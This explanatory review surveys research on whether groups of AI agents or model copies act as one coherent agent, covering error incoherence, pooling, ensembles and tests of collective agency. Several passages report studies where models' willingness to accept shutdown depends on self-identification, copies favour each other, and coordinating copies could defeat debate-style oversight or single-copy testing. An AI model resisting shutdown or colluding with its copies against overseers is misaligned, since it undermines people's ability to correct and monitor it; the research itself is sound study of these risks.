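Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, A, 60% of the time and B the rest. Representing A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1) gives an average answer of (0.6, 0.4). The squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The variance is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48, so the total error is 0.8 and the error incoherence is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6.

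The models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Even on the same question, a model's errors were more incoherent in its longer attempts than in its shorter ones, although accuracy was similar. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones.

To test ensembles, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. For each group size E, up to 32, they formed ten non-overlapping groups and averaged the answers' probabilities within each group. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, while bias stayed the same. In the example with answers A and B, averaging ten samples would reduce the variance from 0.48 to 0.048 and leave the squared bias at 0.32, so error incoherence would fall from 0.6 to 0.13.

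An ensemble therefore shows its members' shared tendencies more steadily, including their shared mistakes. Its remaining errors are more consistent, so they may look more like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

A majority vote amplifies the most common answer, unlike an average, which preserves the mix of answers. If a model choosing between two answers is right 60% of the time, a vote among 11 independent samples is right about 75% of the time, and a large enough vote is almost always right. Voting can therefore remove bias as well as variance. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, a large vote is almost always wrong.

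Voting and averaging both require several attempts from the same starting point. Hägele and colleagues caution that this may be impractical for agents whose actions are irreversible. For example, an orchestrator can't average 32 payments after sending them, as it could with 32 answers to an exam question. The agents could vote on each action before taking it, but if they have different plans, the winning actions may not form a coherent plan.

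Hägele and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes this interpretation, objecting that their paper and its publicity confuse a technical definition of "incoherence" with the ordinary meaning of the word. Error incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error incoherence of almost 1, even though it almost always does what it was trained to do.

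High error incoherence also doesn't imply that a model has no goal. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses moves at random so that opponents can't exploit a pattern. Low error incoherence doesn't imply coherence either. The three models in the first table vote the same way every time, so their votes have no variance, but their majority preferences still form a cycle.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that some of the experimental results also have a plausible explanation unrelated to the models being tested. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

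### Pooling agents with different goals

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) study when agents benefit from combining into one. They model an agent as a set of probabilities for the outcomes it might bring about, and define its utility for each outcome as the logarithm of that probability. They chose this definition because language models are trained to maximize the log probability of their training text.

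Linear pooling averages the agents' probabilities, as in the o4-mini experiment. Logarithmic pooling multiplies them, so the probability of outcome o is proportional to

P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · …,

where the weights β add up to 1. This is equivalent to averaging the agents' utilities and converting the result back into probabilities. With fixed weights, the combined agent therefore has a fixed utility function, which is a weighted sum like Harsanyi's. A member gains by joining if it gets a higher expected utility when the pool chooses the outcome than when it chooses alone, using its own probabilities.

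With only two possible outcomes, two agents with different probabilities can't both gain from pooling, because the pool's probability always lies between theirs. For example, if two equally weighted agents choose A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, the pool chooses A with probability 0.79. Both agents prefer A, so the less decided one gains and the more decided one loses. If two agents prefer different outcomes, both lose.

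With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. In a construction from Lee and colleagues, two agents mostly favor a shared plan, and each has a side project the other strongly opposes.

| Who chooses | Shared plan | Agent 1's project | Agent 2's project | Agent 1's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 | −0.333 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.204 |
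| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | −0.561 |

Agent 2's results are the same by symmetry. Multiplying the probabilities lets each agent's strong opposition suppress the other's project, which makes the shared plan more likely. Linear pooling is like picking a member at random and letting it decide. Lee and colleagues prove that, with any number of outcomes, linear pooling can't make one member better off without making another worse off.

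Logarithmic pooling doesn't guarantee that every agent gains either. For some groups, no choice of weights lets every agent gain. A team can also gain by joining a larger pool while one of the team's members loses.

The gains in the table depend partly on the baseline. If agent 1 always chose the shared plan instead of sampling from its own distribution, its utility would be ln 0.899, or about −0.106, which is better than it gets from the pool. The pool helps by making the choice less random, which each agent could have done alone.

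Lee and colleagues also apply the model to personas inside a single language model. Suppose training gives more weight to a helpful persona while barely changing the model's overall behavior. If similar personas don't lose weight, a persona that pulls in the opposite direction must gain some. This result is theoretical, and Lee and colleagues don't claim to have identified such personas in a real model.

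### What copies of one model can add

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) shows when combining the outputs of identical copies of a model produces an output that no single copy would produce under any available prompt. In its framework, an output contains different amounts of several characteristics, and the model can't produce every combination. A prompt acts as a reward, but it can only reward broad features that mix these characteristics. Each copy produces the output with the highest reward that its abilities and computing budget allow.

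They prove that combining copies can add something only through one or more of three mechanisms:

- Feasibility expansion produces an output that is beyond the model's abilities. Suppose the model can't write a good report without including one of two kinds of error. If two copies make different errors, keeping only what their reports have in common removes both.
- Support expansion combines characteristics that a single prompt can't produce together. Suppose a designer wants half a unit each of two characteristics, and each unit of either adds 1 to a different feature. A unit of a third characteristic adds 0.6 to both features. A prompt that rewards both features will produce the third characteristic, because 0.6 of each feature is better than 0.5. But the designer can prompt one copy for each feature and average their outputs.
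- Binding set contraction removes something that every prompt encourages. Suppose the model can add only as much filler as it has substance, and every available prompt rewards filler more than substance. Each copy will then add as much filler as it can. If two copies add different filler, keeping only what they have in common leaves the substance.

Of the three mechanisms, only feasibility expansion always adds something. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan give a stricter condition that is necessary and sufficient for combining outputs to add something. The combined output must differ enough from each copy's output, and in a way that works for all the copies at once. So if a model has no limits on what it can produce, keeping only what the copies have in common never adds anything, however crude the prompts are. Adding the outputs together can still help, because it can overcome the limits of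 prompting.

They illustrated the mechanisms by asking GPT-4o-mini for lists of research papers. In the test of support expansion, they wanted a mix of complexity theory and macroeconomics, but the prompts could mention only computer science theory and economics. Combining one list from each prompt gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics. The closest result from a single prompt was 74% and 0%. A prompt that named the two narrower topics gave 52% and 51% (a paper could count toward both), so a more precise prompt would have made the second copy unnecessary. The advantages in the other two tests were smaller. Tests with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini supported all three mechanisms in almost every variation.

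These results also limit what an overseer can learn by testing one copy. In the support expansion example, no reward based on the two features explains an equal mix of the first two characteristics, because the third always scores higher on both. An overseer who tested one copy with every available prompt would never see that mix, although two copies can easily produce it.

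## Many instances of one model

Two copies of a model have the same weights but can still have different goals. Suppose two instances are each repairing a different program, and only one can use a fast machine tonight. If each has the goal "both repairs pass their tests", they rank every outcome the same way and can agree on who should get the machine. But if each has the goal "my repair passes its tests", the word "my" refers to a different repair for each instance. An outcome in which only the first repair passes is worth 1 to the first instance and 0 to the second, so they compete for the machine however alike the copies are.

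Training may not determine which of these goals a model ends up with. If developers score each run separately and runs can't affect one another, both goals produce the same behavior and therefore the same reward. The behavior differs only when instances share a machine, a budget or a deadline.

Rival instances can still act as one maximizer, but they need the same arrangements that would unite unrelated agents. For example, an orchestrator could assign the machine to a single objective.

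### What an instance counts as itself

The meaning of "my" also depends on what a model treats as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models to say that "I" refers to one of five things: the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that contained no wishes or value judgments.

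Before this training, the models described an identical deployment as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers, even though it had the same weights, context, goal and preferences. Afterward, the figure depended on what the models identified with: 70% for their weights, 80% for their goal, 83% for their preferences and 0% for the running process.

The training also changed the models' decisions. Models that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown in 74% of answers if an identical deployment would take over, but in only 18% if an unrelated one would. The untrained models approved in 47% and 58% of answers, respectively. Each model made these hypothetical decisions alone, so the results don't show that instances would work together.

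In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested how much models value another instance's success. In their simulation, each instance pays 10 credits a round to keep running and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It chooses between packages of tasks that pay different amounts to itself and to another model.

GPT Sol 5.6 valued the other model's credits as much as its own if the prompt described that model as its continuation, as its fork, or as having different weights but similar goals. It valued them less if the prompt described the other model only as having the same weights. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other model's credits as much as its own, including those of models with different weights. In these tests, shared weights were neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to value another's credits as much as its own.

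The results also depended heavily on wording. GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown to give its "continuation" 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' dispositions change with how a task is framed. They also note that instances can behave the same way whether they value each other or only share a goal, so it is hard to tell which explains incidents where instances gave up their own tasks.

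### A shared goal with a bad equilibrium

Even if instances share a goal completely, they may not achieve it. Suppose two copies must each choose file format A or B without talking to each other. This is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same payoff:

| | Copy 2 chooses A | Copy 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 chooses A | 1 | 0 |
| Copy 1 chooses B | 0 | 2 |

Both copies would prefer to meet at B. But if both choose A, a copy that switches alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. Both choosing A is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. A copy should choose B only if it thinks the other will choose B with probability above ⅓.

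Training can lead to either equilibrium. If both copies share one set of weights and each chooses A with probability p, the expected payoff is p² + 2(1 − p)², which is lowest at p = ⅔. Training that improves the payoff in small steps will therefore end at B if p starts below ⅔ and at A if it starts above.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the players are interchangeable, any local optimum this kind of training reaches is a Nash equilibrium. The players can have different starting positions, provided that each was equally likely to get any of them when the developers chose the strategy. But the theorem guarantees only that no copy can improve the result by changing its own strategy alone. In the example, this guarantee applies to A as well as B.

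Communication removes the problem if the copies believe each other. Copy 1 can announce that it will choose B, and it has no reason to lie because both copies get the same payoff. Copy 2's best response is to choose B too. The message doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, since copy 1 should still choose B if it thinks there is more than a ⅓ chance that copy 2 will.

The copies can also reach B without a message. If copy 1 is sure that copy 2 will make the same choice it does, the only possible results are both choosing A and both choosing B, so it should choose B. B is still the better choice if the copies make the same choice only 60% of the time, since its expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A.

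This reasoning treats a copy's decision as evidence about the other's, which evidential decision theory allows. Causal decision theory considers only what a decision causes. A causal reasoner that expected the other copy to choose A would also choose A, because its choice can't change the other's.

Perrault and Wilder looked for this reasoning by telling models that the simulation would run many times and that success meant a high average score for the model. A model that expects its copies to decide as it does should favor them over other models. Claude Fable 5.1 began to value credits for its continuation or fork above credits for other models, while GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 mostly kept more credits for themselves.

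### When copies should do different things

Deciding alike can also hurt a group of agents. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, two self-driving taxis serve some people who need to go home and others who need to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they make the same trip. Two copies that always make the same choice get 1. If each tosses its own coin, they split up half the time and get 1.5 on average.

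Neither taxi can improve on 1.5 by changing its strategy alone, because any choice it makes has a 50% chance of matching the other taxi's coin toss. Getting 2 requires a way to distinguish the copies, such as a message or a serial number. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside degenerate cases, small coordinated changes that treat the players differently can improve a locally optimal shared strategy if and only if some player randomizes.

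With more agents, randomizing can become much less useful. Suppose ten robots get a reward of 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. They get 0 for any other combination. If each robot chose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one would choose b only about 39% of the time. Without a way to pick one robot for action b, they should all choose a.

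### Bold copies in a cautious group

A group can maximize a fixed utility function even if its members don't appear to. Suppose 1,000 copies pool their credits, and the group's utility is the natural logarithm of the total. Each copy can take 1 credit for sure or flip a fair coin to win either 3 credits or nothing.

The group also has 1 credit in reserve. Without it, the group would reject any plan that had a chance of leaving it with nothing, because the logarithm of the total approaches minus infinity as the total approaches zero.

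| Copies that gamble | Expected utility, independent flips | Expected utility, one shared flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| 250 | 7.03 | 6.97 |
| 1,000 | 7.31 | 4.00 |

If the flips are independent, all the copies should gamble, because the total will almost certainly be close to 1,500. If one flip decides every gamble and all the copies gamble, the group ends up with either 3,001 credits or 1, so if they must all make the same choice, none should gamble. The group can do slightly better than that if about 250 copies gamble, which identical copies can arrange by each gambling with a probability of ¼.

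In both cases, each copy chooses between 1 credit for sure and an even chance of 3 credits or nothing. If it gambles when the flips are independent and refuses when they are shared, no utility function of its own credits can explain both choices, but a utility function of the group's total can. An overseer who logged only individual results could therefore conclude that the copies were inconsistent, even though the group was coherent.

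An online essay, *Agents which are EU-maximizing as a group are not EU-maximizing individually*, makes a related argument that traders violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory when they all choose the same trade, get independent results and pool their returns. Under this axiom, if an agent prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't reverse the preference.

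A small example shows how the violation arises. Two traders have 8 credits each and want to maximize the expected logarithm of their total. Each can keep its credits or bet them on a coin flip that leaves it with either 24 or 1. The expected logarithm is 2.773 if both keep and 2.751 if both bet, so keeping is better. But if each trader separately tosses another coin to decide whether to keep or bet, the expected logarithm is 2.797. This mixture is better than keeping because half the time only one trader takes the risk. If a trader maximized the expected utility of its own credits and preferred keeping to betting, it would never prefer a mixture of the two to keeping.

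A commenter on the essay asks why these traders don't count as expected-utility maximizers, since they may just be less cautious when their own wealth is a small part of the total. The traders violate the axiom if an observer defines the outcomes as their own credits, but not if the observer defines them as team totals.

The essay covers only independent results, for which the violation fades as the number of traders grows because each trader comes closer to maximizing its expected credits. The violation also disappears if every trader gets the same result. The total is then the number of traders times one trader's credits, so its logarithm is a constant plus the logarithm of one trader's credits, and each trader acts like an ordinary but cautious maximizer.

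Instances of one model can make the same mistakes, so their gambles may be partly correlated. Suppose the 1,000 copies are split into equal groups, and each group shares one coin flip. If all the copies must make the same choice, they should gamble if there are five groups but not if there are four. An operator who assumes the risks are independent may therefore let a fleet take far too many risks.

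### Whether one instance is consistent

These examples assume that each instance acts on a fixed utility function. Tests of real language models support this only in part.

The best-known positive result, now mostly of historical interest, is from 2023, when Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods in decisions about risk, delayed payments, sharing and food. Andrews reports that its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But with only two goods and a limited number of budgets, an inconsistent agent has few chances to make choices that contradict each other.

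Andrews also describes a 2025 study by Wen, which found that giving a model a role, such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist", made its choices substantially less consistent with GARP. This matters for large deployments, where operators often give instances different roles. Rawat adds that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

Newer studies test individual axioms. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that most models can compare almost any two options and that all reliably prefer more to less. The models do worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding a third option can change how strongly a model favors one of the original two.

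*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests reasoning models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. In its tests, a model fails completeness if it says it can't decide or if its answer depends on the order of the options. The researchers told the models to maximize money in the continuity and independence tests, so those tests measure how well a model follows a given goal, not whether it already has one. Andrews reviews evidence on the same four axioms and reports that violations are widespread, but that models comply substantially better when they use more reasoning tokens.

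### One ranking, many rankings or none

A model may give different answers to the same question, so researchers test the probabilities of its choices. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) examines whether those probabilities fit a single ranking with errors or a mixture of several consistent rankings.

A fleet's choices can fit a mixture of rankings without fitting any single ranking. For example, if its instances were split evenly among the three rankings in the Condorcet paradox, each instance would be consistent, but the fleet's majority preferences would form a cycle.

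Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied both tests to moral choices. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or physical care, and pairing the principles gave 21 comparisons. They used six sets of acts, each less severe than the last, and presented every pair in both orders, so each model produced 12 sets of choices.

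| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| A single ranking predicts at least 50% of choices on every pair | 36 |
| A single ranking predicts at least 90% of choices on every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of rankings explains all the choice probabilities | 13 |

GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, passing the 50% test in 10 of its 12 sets and the 90% test in 6. But in 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the order of the two acts changed the ranking or the pattern of violations.

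Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choice probabilities across its 12 sets. The averaged choices of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 sets did individually.

Averaging across a fleet of differently prompted instances could likewise produce a consistent ranking that describes none of them.

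*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) provides evidence that the inconsistencies aren't just random noise. Suppose a model gives each option one hidden score, adds independent random noise of the same kind to every score and picks the option with the higher result. If it chooses x over y 60% of the time and y over z 70% of the time, it should choose x over z at least 70% of the time. The moral choices of gpt-oss-20b violated this rule even with controls in place. Several hidden rankings predicted such choices better than one did.

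In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) tested whether any mixture of rankings could explain a model's choices. They told GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash to buy themselves one of 18 Apple Watches. They used 8,807 menus of these watches, including every pair and triple, and asked each model to choose from each menu 2,000 times, with the watches in random order.

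A random utility model can describe a population in which each member has its own strict ranking and the mix of rankings stays the same across menus. The test rejected this description for both language models. The estimated distance from the nearest such population had a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 14.8 for GPT-6 Luna and 5.5 to 9.0 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. So even instances with very different tastes in watches couldn't have produced either model's choices, unless those tastes depended on what else was on the menu.

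Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off, and the watch prompt asked only for the number of the chosen option. Models that reason before answering may be more consistent. The results still matter for fleets that make many quick decisions, because they show that identical weights don't guarantee a fixed ranking even within one narrow task.

### Preferences that appear only in groups

Interaction can also give a group a preference that its members didn't have at the start. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds, but its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a larger group.

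The researchers used the older models GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1, and all the agents in a group were copies of the same model. To simulate large groups, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in every possible memory state, then drew choices from these probabilities. The 2025 preprint of *Group size effects* describes a check of the probabilities against text that Phi-4 generated. They differed significantly in 4 of 64 memory states, about as many as chance would produce.

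Flint and colleagues found that interaction in groups of 24 could amplify or reverse a model's bias, or create one where the model had been neutral. Individually, the four models had nearly identical tendencies for the words "her" and "his". But QwQ-32B groups and Phi-4 groups tended to settle on "her", while GPT-4o groups and Llama groups tended towards "his".

Testing one fresh instance of a model can mislead, because you can't predict from its choice before the first round how it will respond to a history of matches and mismatches. For example, Llama initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more instances favored "gay".

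Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the chance that the group settled on "African" was 60% with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and essentially 100% with 1,000. A few lucky early matches can decide the result in a small group, but they average out in a large one, so the result depends mostly on how the model typically responds to its memories.

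Above a threshold group size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". Large Llama groups never agreed on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more".

An overseer who knew the threshold could forecast the group's choice with confidence, although testing one fresh copy might have suggested the opposite choice. But this predictability isn't evidence of a utility function, because a choice between only two words can't reveal cyclic preferences. Flint and colleagues let any agent interact with any other and never mixed different models, so real deployments may behave differently.

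*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) finds a related effect in groups of 20 to 500 agents running Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B or GPT-5 mini. It describes each agent's choice between two opinions with two numbers: how strongly the agent follows the majority, and how much it favors one opinion when the group is evenly split. In larger groups, agents followed the majority just as strongly or slightly more so, while their bias toward one opinion tended to be smaller.

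A strong enough majority can keep a group at an opinion that its members slightly disfavor. In the standard model of this kind, which comes from the physics of magnets, an agent chooses opinion A with probability

½[1 + tanh(βm + h)],

where m is the share of the group that holds A minus the share that holds B, β is the pull of the majority and h is the agent's own bias. If β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 55% of the time. But if nearly everyone starts with B, about 90% of a large group will keep choosing B. The group's opinion then depends on its history as well as on the agents' preferences, so copies of the same group can end up with opposite opinions.

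### Aligned agents that still fail their users

Instances of one model often act for different people, so their goals differ even if each serves its user perfectly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each person delegates to one agent and only the agents act. The paper measures how well each agent's preferences match its user's, how well each agent pursues its own preferences, how closely the agents' preferences agree, and how well the agents cooperate.

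Their measure of cooperation compares what the agents achieve with the worst Nash equilibrium and the best possible result. In the game with file formats A and B, the worst equilibrium is for each copy to choose A with probability ⅔, which has an expected payoff of ⅔. Copies that are stuck at A therefore score

(1 − ⅔) / (2 − ⅔) = ¼,

although their goals are identical and neither copy can do better alone.

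Sourbut and colleagues prove that agents can lose almost everything even if they serve their users perfectly, respond optimally to each other and have almost the same preferences. A standard puzzle called the traveler's dilemma shows how. Two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and each receives credits equal to the lower number. If the numbers differ, the agent that named the lower one gets 2 extra credits and the other loses 2.

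If both name 100, each gets 100. But either could name 99 and get 101. The other agent would then do better by naming 98, and the undercutting continues until both name 2. The agents agree about nearly everything, since a higher minimum is good for both, but the small reward for undercutting leaves each with 98 fewer credits. Two copies that expected to decide alike would both name 100.

Better cooperation doesn't fully solve the problem. If agents serve their users perfectly and always maximize the sum of their own utilities, the outcome is Pareto-efficient for the users. But the agents may still weigh the users wrongly, because an agent whose utilities cover a wider range has more influence on the sum.

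Sourbut and colleagues tested these relationships on small, randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. Users did better as each of the four measures improved. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games.

They also found that alignment was much easier than capability to estimate from limited data. If agents always fail to coordinate, their log may never include the better outcomes they could have reached. The proposed method for estimating capability therefore requires observations of agents acting alone as well as together.

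## Tests for whether a group is one agent

An overseer can't tell whether a group acts as one agent just from knowing that its members share weights or even goals, so the group itself has to be tested. Researchers have proposed measurements based on how a group responds to outside changes, how predictable it is as a whole, and how much profit it makes. These measurements can give conflicting results for the same group because they capture different properties.

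### Predicting the group under interventions

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* counts a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, with one agent in place of several, correctly predicts what the group does. The predictions must hold under interventions, which are outside changes to the system, such as raising a price or rewriting a member's goal. A goal that fits the group's past behavior can fail to predict what it does after such a change.

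The analyst starts with two models of the group. The detailed model includes every member, what each one wants and how each one adapts when circumstances change, while the simple model has a single agent with a utility function. The analyst also needs a mapping from events and interventions in the detailed model to those in the simple one.

The test compares two ways of working out the effect of an intervention. The analyst can intervene in the detailed model, work out what the members do and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and work out what the single agent does. If the answers agree for every intervention in the dictionary, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. Agents with a constant utility function fit any behavior, so the paper excludes them by calling an agent non-trivial only if some change in its circumstances would change its policy.

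### An actor and a critic

The paper's main example is the actor-critic method, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic's utility depends on how accurate its predictions are, and the actor's depends on what the critic predicts, so neither part has reward as its utility.

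Suppose the first action leads to a good state 30% of the time and the second does so 80% of the time. Otherwise, each leads to a bad state. The good state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 for the first action and 0.74 for the second, so the actor picks the second. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.66 and 0.26, and the actor switches to the first action. A single agent that maximized reward would make the same choices. The paper proves that the choices match under any change to the rewards or to the effects of the actions.

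This explains why the system as a whole behaves as if it had an incentive to influence the state of the world, even though the standard method for finding incentives in a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has one.

The result depends on which interventions the dictionary includes. The simple model has no critic, so the dictionary has no entry for tampering with one. If someone fixed the critic's predictions so that the first action always looked better, the actor would choose that action whatever the rewards were, and the pair would stop maximizing reward. The test would not count this failure against the pair. Passing the test therefore shows that a group behaves as one agent only under the interventions in the dictionary.

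### Members that never adapt

The paper also proves that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every member keeps the same policy whatever happens to the rest of the system.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so a member with a fixed policy can still act differently as conditions change. For example, a thermostat turns on the heater whenever the room is below 20 degrees. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, an agent that wanted warmth would reverse its policy, but the thermostat would keep switching the heater on. A building with a thousand such thermostats isn't an agent in this sense, however well it normally controls the temperature.

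The proof also requires that every intervention in the simple model correspond to one in the detailed model, and that the dictionary not merge different observations. If it merged them, the group's policy could appear to change just because one of the merged situations had become more common.

The paper suggests using results like this to check oversight schemes that rely on agents working against each other. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question to help a judge find the truth, and the scheme can fail if the models pursue a joint goal. But it isn't clear how the proposition applies to language models. A deployed model usually has fixed weights, so strictly speaking, its policy (the mapping from everything it reads to what it does) never adapts. The policy counts as adapting only if the analyst treats the information in the prompt as part of the language model's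 circumstances or includes its training in the detailed model.

### Why a shared goal can fail the test

Two agents with the same utility function can fail the strict test. The paper's example has the same payoffs as the game with file formats A and B, in which both agents would prefer to settle on B but can get stuck on A.

The detailed model treats the agents as separate. If each makes its best response to the other, this model has two solutions, one at A and one at B. The simple model treats them as a single agent in charge of both choices. That agent would always choose B, so A is a possible outcome only in the detailed model.

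The pair passes if each agent uses first-mover rationality, choosing the option that would be best if the other agent then adapted to it. Both agents choose B, as a single agent would. Whether two agents form a collective agent can therefore depend on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want.

The strict test compares which outcomes are possible, not how often they happen. A pair of best responders that matched a single agent's choice in 999 of 1,000 games would still fail, so applications need a version that measures the size of the error.

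### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

The paper tries such a version on a simulated world of five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The interventions lower a, as a tax or a campaign might. The detailed model calculates how all the citizens vote in equilibrium, while the simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form.

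A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers then tested it on 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels that would occur without an intervention.

| Voting rule | Change in error | Baseline error | One-agent model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | −95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
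| Median | −88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | +9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their utility functions, payments remove any reason to lie, and the country picks the level that maximizes the total. If two citizens have utilities 10q − q² and 6q − 2q², the total is 16q − 3q², which has the same form. The one-agent model is therefore exactly right by construction, and the error of 0.062 comes from estimating it. The result for median voting is more informative because nothing guaranteed a good fit. Under the random-dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for each country, so the intervention alone doesn't determine the result.

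The low errors are weaker evidence of agency than they seem, because the translation is so flexible. In the simple model, each country pollutes

q = α/2 − δQ,

where α is its taste for pollution and δ is its dislike of the world total. The researchers kept δ fixed and let the network choose every country's α after seeing all the changes in preferences. But any pollution levels at all fit this formula if α = 2(q + δQ). A country that perversely polluted more whenever its citizens wanted less would also pass, provided that the network could learn the pattern. The simulation therefore mostly shows that the outcome under two of the rules is a learnable function of what citizens want. A stricter test would fix the translation before looking at the results, just as an observer should define the outcomes before testing for GARP.

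The researchers also chose the quadratic utility function, simulated all the voters and deliberately favored simplicity over realism. Their framework describes groups that have reached an equilibrium, so it doesn't cover agents that are still learning or whose strategies cycle, as the prices in Scarf's economy do.

### Lack of a goal or lack of ability

A group may also fail a behavioral test because it is unable to reach its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a single agent, gpt-oss-20b, which had to find its way to a target square on a grid. The agent made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, although its goal was the same.

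When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. An observer might conclude from these mistakes that the model's goal was to collect keys, but it may only have been following a habit from puzzles in which keys matter.

Arghal and colleagues recommend examining a model's internal activations as well as its behavior. In their tests, the activations contained a rough map of the grid and the model's planned moves. Examining activations would be harder with a group, because each member has its own and the group's apparent goal may not appear in any of them.

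### Ten agents guess a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, proposes a test that needs only a log of what each agent did, without a causal model or interventions. In the main experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 (April 2025) each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden number. The agents can't communicate, see each other's guesses or find out how many players there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

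Agents that all follow the same strategy usually lose. Suppose there are ten agents and the hidden number is 83. If everyone guesses 8, the total is 80, and if everyone guesses 9, it is 90. The group can win if three agents guess 9 and seven guess 8, but they all get the same feedback and have no way to agree on which three should guess 9.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explains the game and recommends guessing the middle of the remaining range.
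- The persona prompt adds an invented identity, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The theory-of-mind prompt keeps the persona and also asks the agent to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

### The whole minus the parts

The test uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity helps predict another. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Let Vₜ be the group's error in round t, meaning its total minus the hidden number, and let Xₖ,ₜ be agent k's guess minus an equal share of the hidden number. Riedl sorts each of these into "high" or "low" and calculates

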